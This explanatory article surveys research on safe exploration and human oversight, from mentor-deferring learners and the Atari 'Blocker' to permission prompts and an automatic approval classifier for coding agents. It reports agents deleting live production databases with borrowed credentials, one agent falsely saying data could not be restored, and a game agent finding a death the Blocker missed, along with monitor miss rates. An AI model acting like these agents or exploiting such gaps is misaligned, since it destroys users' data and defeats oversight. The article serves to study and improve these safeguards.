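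The second proof shows that caution can fail too. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 rounds every situation is at distance 1,000, and L = 1. A coin flip decides whether committing always earns 1 or always earns −999, and the learner can't find out which without committing. Committing even once carries a 50% chance of losing 999, while never committing carries a 50% chance of missing out on 1,000, so the expected loss is about 500 either way. In a run twice as long, with situations twice as far away, both losses double, so the average loss per round doesn't approach zero as runs get longer.

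Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. With L = 1, the expected loss in any situation within that distance is at most 13.8, plus a small amount for cells that extend past the edge. The learner could make up for that loss with about 14 very good actions.

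The algorithm divides the region into small cells and keeps an average of the rewards in each. It commits unless an optimistic estimate of the cell's reward is negative. Suppose the average reward in a cell is −0.5, the statistical uncertainty is 0.2, and rewards can vary by 0.1 within the cell. The optimistic estimate is −0.2, so the algorithm never commits there again. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero.

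This takes much longer when situations are complex. For a million rounds, the region has about 2,800 cells if one number describes each situation, 600,000 if two do, and 44 million if three do. With three, the learner doesn't have enough rounds to try each cell even once. Liaw and Plaut suggest using results from neighbouring cells, which their algorithm ignores.

The learner still does harm to learn, because it stops committing in a bad cell only after enough bad results. Whether a loss counts as catastrophic in the model also depends on the length of the run. A longer run gives the algorithm a larger trusted region, which lets it risk larger losses. This makes sense for money, but a longer run doesn't make a death any easier to make up for. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no errors that are irreparable however long the run, and suggest studying trap states instead.

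### Bayesian learners that defer to a mentor

A learner can also decide when to ask by keeping a list of hypotheses about the world and updating their probabilities as it gets evidence. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a learner with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor would behave. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

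From time to time, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If the advisor would never take the action under even one of those hypotheses, the learner lets the advisor act instead. The learner also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

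Kosoy's learner can do much better than its advisor. An advisor that never causes harm but picks the best action only 5% of the time is good enough, because the learner learns from the advisor which actions are safe and works out the best plan from the rewards. If the learner plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the bound on the number of delegations rises only tenfold, and the bound on total regret rises a thousandfold. But the method needs a finite number of states and a list of possible environments that includes the true one.

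*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider an infinite list of hypotheses about the world, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent selects the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those hypotheses. It tends to hand over to a mentor when the mentor's way of acting might get much more reward than this plan, and always does so if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. The probability of handing over approaches zero in the long run, and the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

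For any event that has never happened, a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a hypothesis identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this hypothesis under consideration, so any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then picks another plan or hands over to the mentor.

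Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even recognize it when it happens. This is useful for dangers the designers haven't thought of, but it requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1% and its twin with 0.01%. To keep the chance of causing the event below 5%, the bound requires β to be at least 99.9995%. A long period in which only the mentor acts would help, because it raises the probability of the true hypothesis before the agent takes over.

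The theorem covers good and bad events alike, so the agent may also avoid harmless new events. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer assures that the agent won't cause it again. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues used distances instead of probabilities to avoid this problem, though they say it would be premature to abandon the Bayesian approach.

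### Safety labels between rounds

All these mentors have to be available while the learner acts. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), the learner can save its questions for later. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that mustn't fall down the stairs or vacuum up its owner's belongings. Between cleaning runs, the owner looks at situations the robot has seen and labels possible actions in them as safe or unsafe. The robot can ask only about situations it has reached, but it can ask about actions it hasn't tried there, so the labels avoid the problem of one-sided feedback.

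The SABRE algorithm starts with a set of possible safety rules and a policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It discards every rule that contradicts a label. The robot takes an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe or the known safe policy would take it. Suppose the owner has labelled driving forward as safe at one metre from the stairs and unsafe at 20 centimetres, and every possible rule is a minimum distance. The remaining rules then classify the distances in between differently. The robot can drive up to the one-metre mark, see what lies just beyond it, and ask the owner about that after the run.

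SABRE steers the robot towards situations where the rules give different answers. A robot that only pursued its task might rarely reach them, so it would learn the limits slowly. Yes-or-no labels also give less information than the measured margins that SafeOpt uses.

If the true rule is in the set and the labels are correct, the robot is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, even during training. Bennett and colleagues also prove that the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of runs as the robot gets closer to the best safe policy. In a small simulated task with 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and came close to the best possible reward. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the situation-action combinations it encountered. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar reward sooner but took many unsafe actions.

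### A mentor who is safe and available

The guarantees in both papers by Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per round has only a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for a million rounds. A learner that copied this mentor perfectly over those rounds would have no regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The 2024 paper advises that it may be better not to use the system at all if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

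Mentors may also be safer when they act than when they supervise. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a complicated sequence themselves. Their theorem therefore relies on the mentor's own actions, not on whether the mentor would spot a dangerous proposal and step in.

Answering takes time as well. The 158,000 questions in the example with a single switching point would take about 2,600 hours at a minute each, more than a year of full-time work. The theorems also assume that the answer arrives before the learner has to act, but a human driver may not be able to answer that quickly in an emergency. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own supervisor.

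### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

An algorithm that asks only in unfamiliar situations has to recognize them. The algorithms with a mentor don't need L as an input, which is an advantage over SafeOpt and over Liaw and Plaut's method. But their total risk is proportional to L, so an engineer who doesn't know L can't calculate how safe the learner is.

These algorithms also need exact distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. Suppose a learner meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and its detector misses 1 in 1,000. The learner then acts alone in about ten of them, and the theorems give no useful limit on the harm it may do there.

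### When holding back does harm

Liaw and Plaut's learner can abstain in any situation without penalty. This is a reasonable assumption for a grocer's program, which can leave an item out of the order with little loss to the customer. But a doctor who withholds a treatment may be letting a patient get worse, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. If holding back can also be catastrophic, a learner with no other information can't tell which choice is safe, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

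Bennett and colleagues make the weaker assumption that some known policy is safe in every situation the robot can get into. They note that this policy could be to stand still, end the run early, or have an expert take over. For a car at speed, handing over to an expert may be the only safe option, and it works only if a driver is ready.

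## A person blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

A learner that asks for help has to recognize when it needs help. It doesn't have to do this if a person watches every action and blocks the dangerous ones before they happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*, probably the first full test of human pre-screening during an agent's training. They wanted the agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, and the person to be able to stop watching after a few hours.

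### How the Blocker takes over

Saunders and colleagues let the person decide what counts as a catastrophe, which is any action the person finds unacceptable even at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, for example, but it mustn't hit a pedestrian. Their method, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), has three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead and gives the agent a penalty. The program records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
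2. With the game paused, a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person and oversees the agent permanently.

The penalty lets the agent learn that an action is harmful without causing the harm. The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. The researchers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions but lets few harmful ones through, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

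The person doesn't have to play well. Saunders points out in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than saying which action is best. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may still miss a complicated route to disaster, but the catastrophes in these experiments were easy to foresee.

### Three games

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Saunders and Sastry acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

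| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

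Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but at that rate an agent still dies about 1,000 times in ten million frames.

Blocking didn't seem to slow learning. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on agents with other designs, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. So for a danger this simple, one set of labels can protect many agents.

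### Agents that forget past catastrophes

The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty for catastrophic actions but were not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them.

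Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had explained why an agent returns to dangers it has learned to avoid. Once it avoids a danger, its new experience contains almost no examples of that danger. The network keeps adjusting to the new experience and gradually loses what it learned from the old. Eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve this, because catastrophes become a smaller and smaller share of it. A hundred catastrophes make up one in 1,000 of 100,000 experiences, but only one in a million of 100 million.

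Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation in Pong by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it could also have made these attempts by chance.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, still learning | Attempts per 1,000 episodes, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 12 | 3 |
| Always its preferred action | 79 | 0 |

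Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%.

The Blocker doesn't forget, because nobody retrains it while it oversees the agent. But it must stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. Lipton and colleagues address forgetting with a second network that predicts catastrophes and lowers the agent's reward near them. Half of this network's training examples always come from a separate memory of dangerous states. Like the lava world's table of catastrophic actions, this memory stays empty until the agent has caused some harm.

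### A death the Blocker didn't recognize

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while fleeing a coyote. Learning agents often discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2. The reward therefore favours an outcome that the researchers had declared a catastrophe.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another form. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others, which is probably why the Blocker didn't stop the agent from waiting there. The death rate rose to almost what it was without oversight.

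The agent can get past the Blocker without any information about it. The agent tries many moves at random, and if the Blocker misses a kind of death that earns points, training makes that death more common. Even if the Blocker misses only one kind of death in a thousand, that kind may then make up most of the deaths it has to catch. The miss rate on the person's examples is therefore a poor predictor of the miss rate later.

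The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data for labelling mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained Blocker cut deaths twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a few wrong labels had caused most of the deaths.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, found a similar gap between tests and training. Their agent had to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After 1,000 labelled steps, their Blocker caught every dangerous action in a separate test set, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times during training. An agent that had a Blocker trained on its own data, but didn't plan with a learned model of the island, ended up in the water 157 times.

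### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

labour = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. Multiplying the three gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

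The number of observations per catastrophe was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and the ratio rose to about 100,000 observations per catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that was this careful from the start would have taken 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. A more careful agent does less harm but makes its overseer wait much longer for examples, so an agent that learns faster can increase the overseer's labour.

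Checking the Blocker thoroughly would take even longer. By the rule of three, it would have to catch 3,000 dangerous actions in a row to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in 1,000. Collecting that many dangerous actions would take about 110 hours at the untrained agent's rate and about 7.6 years at the careful agent's rate.

Dangers that appear late in training also require a person to watch for longer. In all three games the agent could cause a catastrophe from the start. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch it, and conclude that their version of the method wouldn't scale to such games.

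The overseer can save time by making dangers come up sooner. In Space Invaders, an agent that had been penalized for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and rarely passed under the others. Collecting examples for all the barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right. The shorter *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) reports that labelling for this game actually took four hours, compared with an estimated 125 hours to oversee all of training.

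In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) went further, starting some simulated episodes near an obstacle and withholding the penalty for hitting it so the agent wouldn't learn to stay away. Labelling took three to five hours, at about 0.1 seconds per label. Outside a simulator, leading an agent towards danger is acceptable only if the overseer almost never misses a dangerous action. The formula also assumes that the overseer stays equally alert throughout, which is a problem for people who approve a coding agent's commands.

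### Harms that a person can stop at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the overseer can prevent by changing the action just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the overseer can move the paddle up when it is about to enter the forbidden zone. Losing a point is harder to prevent because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer would have to be good enough at the game to recognize the mistake when the agent made it.

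Xu and colleagues tested this limit with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed was 0.025 units per step. In one version it could stop in a single step, and HIRL prevented the catastrophes. In the other it could slow by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed took 13 steps and about 0.15 units. HIRL failed there because the Blocker intervened when the puck was already too close to the barrier to stop. HIRL also failed in three other tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged robot.

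Their own method predicts the puck's next ten steps with a learned world model and has the Blocker check each one. At top speed, the puck covers 0.25 units in ten steps, which is more than its stopping distance, so the warning comes early enough for it to stop. With this method, the puck caused almost no catastrophes in either version. People labelled only real situations here, though they can also label imagined ones.

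Lipton and colleagues found the same limit with their second network. When it learned to recognize danger only a few steps ahead, it reacted only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and it didn't seem to help.

The person also needs time to react. Researchers can slow down a video game but not real traffic. In the 0.8 seconds it took to give a label in Pong, a car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres. Saunders says that even safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

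### Robots that need fewer corrections

Robot researchers now often have a person correct a robot while it trains. The standard system is HIL-SERL, presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). An operator takes over with a hand-held controller, and the robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts. Robot arms learned tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard with near-perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours. For safety during random exploration, the system relies mainly on a low-level controller that limits what the arm can do.

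More recent systems automate many of the corrections. AutoSERL, from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), guides the robot using a single successful demonstration. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to detect when a robot has stopped making progress, and a recovery policy to get it going again. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) adds a scheduler that learns during training when to help. The scheduler can leave the robot's own policy in control, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program with built-in steps for the task.

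Lin and colleagues compared the four systems on five tasks with a real robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel:

| System | Training steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

The longest UniIntervene++ training run lasted 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for only 0.3% of it, or about 24 seconds. That doesn't include time spent watching, and a person still had to be ready to take over. On average, the robot had help in 56% of steps, almost all of it automated.

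Most of the saved labour had little to do with preventing harm. Deng and colleagues say that operators mainly step in when a robot is safe but not making progress. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports the same tendency in eight people who supervised simulated robots, and whose corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases. UniIntervene++ automated this routine help but left safety decisions largely to people, who took over mostly early in training, when the robot might do something unsafe.

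When an agent learns faster, a person doesn't have to watch it for as long. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a delivery robot from scratch in under 15 minutes each, short enough for a person to watch the whole training run.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead let the expert stop watching after the first two runs. From then on, their agent, AIM, requests the expert's help when it predicts that the expert would disagree with its action. In simulated driving, AIM used an expert for about 1,900 of 7,700 steps and then completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% to 62% for other interactive methods given the same amount of expert time. The experts were trained programs that always responded immediately. With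 a real car, nobody would be watching when a danger arose that AIM had failed to predict.

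## Approval of a coding agent's commands before they run

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a computer. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was made by Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

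PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the cloud provider Railway keeps a customer's data. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Without asking anyone, the agent sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume, which held the live data.

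The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to pick up their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway needed two days to recover the lost data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

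Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, accepted a token with far more access than its purpose required, and stored the backups in the same volume as the data. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only safeguard. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it the widest access. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to deletions sent by programs.

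In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, then wrongly told its user that the data couldn't be restored. Fortune reports that Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions by agents from several other vendors.

### Why asking first should work

A permission prompt shows the user a command and waits for approval before running it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user screens actions in advance, as the people who watched the Atari games did, but doesn't need quick reflexes because the agent waits for an answer. A refusal also causes little disruption, because the agent can usually look for another way to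 do the task. If the user catches every dangerous command, this prevents even the first harm.

Approval can prevent harm only if the user understands what the command would do. The command that deleted PocketOS's live database contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number. A reviewer could have seen that it would delete something, but not that the target was the live database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

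*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user approval contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the program to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Users turned the prompts off because a session could produce hundreds of them.

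### People stop reading

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The likely cause is what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one harmless command after another stop checking them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users approve commands without reading them. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 of the 100. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, 13 times the rate for single commands. Some users probably wanted the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to danger, but it does suggest that many people read the plans.

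Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

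To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, its system in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place.

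The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures allow a full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

At the testers' rate, a reviewer lets through more than six dangerous commands on average before stopping one. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed.

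Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Still, approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

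### How the classifier reads the user's permission

Auto mode doesn't check when the agent reads or searches files, or when it edits files inside the project folder, where version control can usually restore the old text. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier is a language model given written rules, unlike the Atari Blocker, which learned from a person's decisions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It compares the action with more than 20 rules against harms such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization or weakening security. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for this particular action.

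Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern. The rules require blocking this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

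The classifier checks an action in two stages. The first is quick, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

In March, Anthropic tested this design on two sets of real actions. One had 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. The other had 52 "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

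| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose ten of an agent's next 10,000 actions are overeager. On average, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. Using both stages would miss 1.7 and block about 40 harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses because interrupting people 850 times would soon bring back the fatigue the classifier was meant to relieve.

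The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

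Auto mode missed 17% of overeager commands in one test and 11% of planted commands in the tester study. Because the tests were different, the lower rate doesn't show that the classifier improved between March and August. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the overeager ones looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal and were probably harder to judge.

### How far to trust the comparison

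Anthropic designed and paid for the tester study, and it sells the product that did better. The testers' own projects weren't at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Developers with their own database at stake might catch more than 13.6%. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every command.

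Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model did the grading, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data.

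These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when both modes are equally dangerous. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, and 60 of each kind contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and people who follow that advice will have more manual sessions in which serious harm is possible.

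The developer Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click OK every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's results on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

### Independent tests of human reviewers

Two studies by outside researchers also found that people approve many of the requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an office agent. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They did better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because half the requests were unsafe and 12 were too few to tire anyone.

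Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one case, a user allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, into which it had copied the full invoice data. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done, volunteers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. When the prompt combined the relevant steps into one statement of their result, they approved 24.2%, although the difference could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt, and volunteers also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

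*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these. For another group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven, and people still approved 46% of them.

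A third group wrote rules in advance, such as never allowing the assistant to delete anything. These people blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which put off the decision, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Adding travel insurance to a trip isn't much like deleting a database, so these results may not apply to programmers. But they show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't ensure that people refuse the right ones.

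### Independent tests of automatic checkers

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed to be ambiguous for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to allow and blocked 37% of legitimate actions. The corresponding rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. There was therefore no clear sign that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

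The main reason was that nobody had told them the limits. In one task, a user asked for the deletion of old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention this, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

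| Checker | Excessive actions approved, rule unstated | Excessive actions approved, rule stated | Legitimate actions blocked, rule unstated | Legitimate actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 excessive actions. Its checker was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds when the rule wasn't stated. A stronger model didn't reliably help any of the checkers.

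When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an excessive action in 384 runs, and Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%. Stating the rules, such as whose files the agent may delete, therefore helped more than a better checker would have. Like the learner in Heaven or Hell, a checker can't infer an unstated limit without information about it. However, the experiment took its rules from the answer key, and real users may forget a rule or get it wrong.

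It is harder to state an agent's limits when they depend on what is on the computer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that the agent should leave alone. The request is clear and the agent can carry it out safely, but deleting all the history is easier.

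The best model tested as a checker judged 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly. It made no mistakes on ordinary steps but did much worse on actions from tasks like the YouTube one. The researchers then had an agent carry out 45 such tasks in full. Without a checker, the agent completed 28 safely and did damage in the other 17. With the checker, it again completed 28 safely and did damage in 15, and the checker stopped it before it finished the other two. The agent had completed one of those two safely without the checker.

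As with the Blocker in the island game, a good score on individual actions didn't lead to good results over whole runs. Newer models would probably do better, and 45 tasks are too few to measure a small improvement precisely.

### What a missed command can still do

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic says it doesn't eliminate risk and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence on fatigue suggests that this advice will work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read each change.

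People and classifiers both miss some dangerous commands, so the damage also depends on what a missed command can do. The PocketOS deletion would have been impossible with a token that could only manage web domains. A 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo, because Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes. Willison is now looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

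Delaying the check until after a command runs helps only if someone can reverse the harm. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the command had run, deleting the page afterwards wouldn't have removed any copies people had already made.

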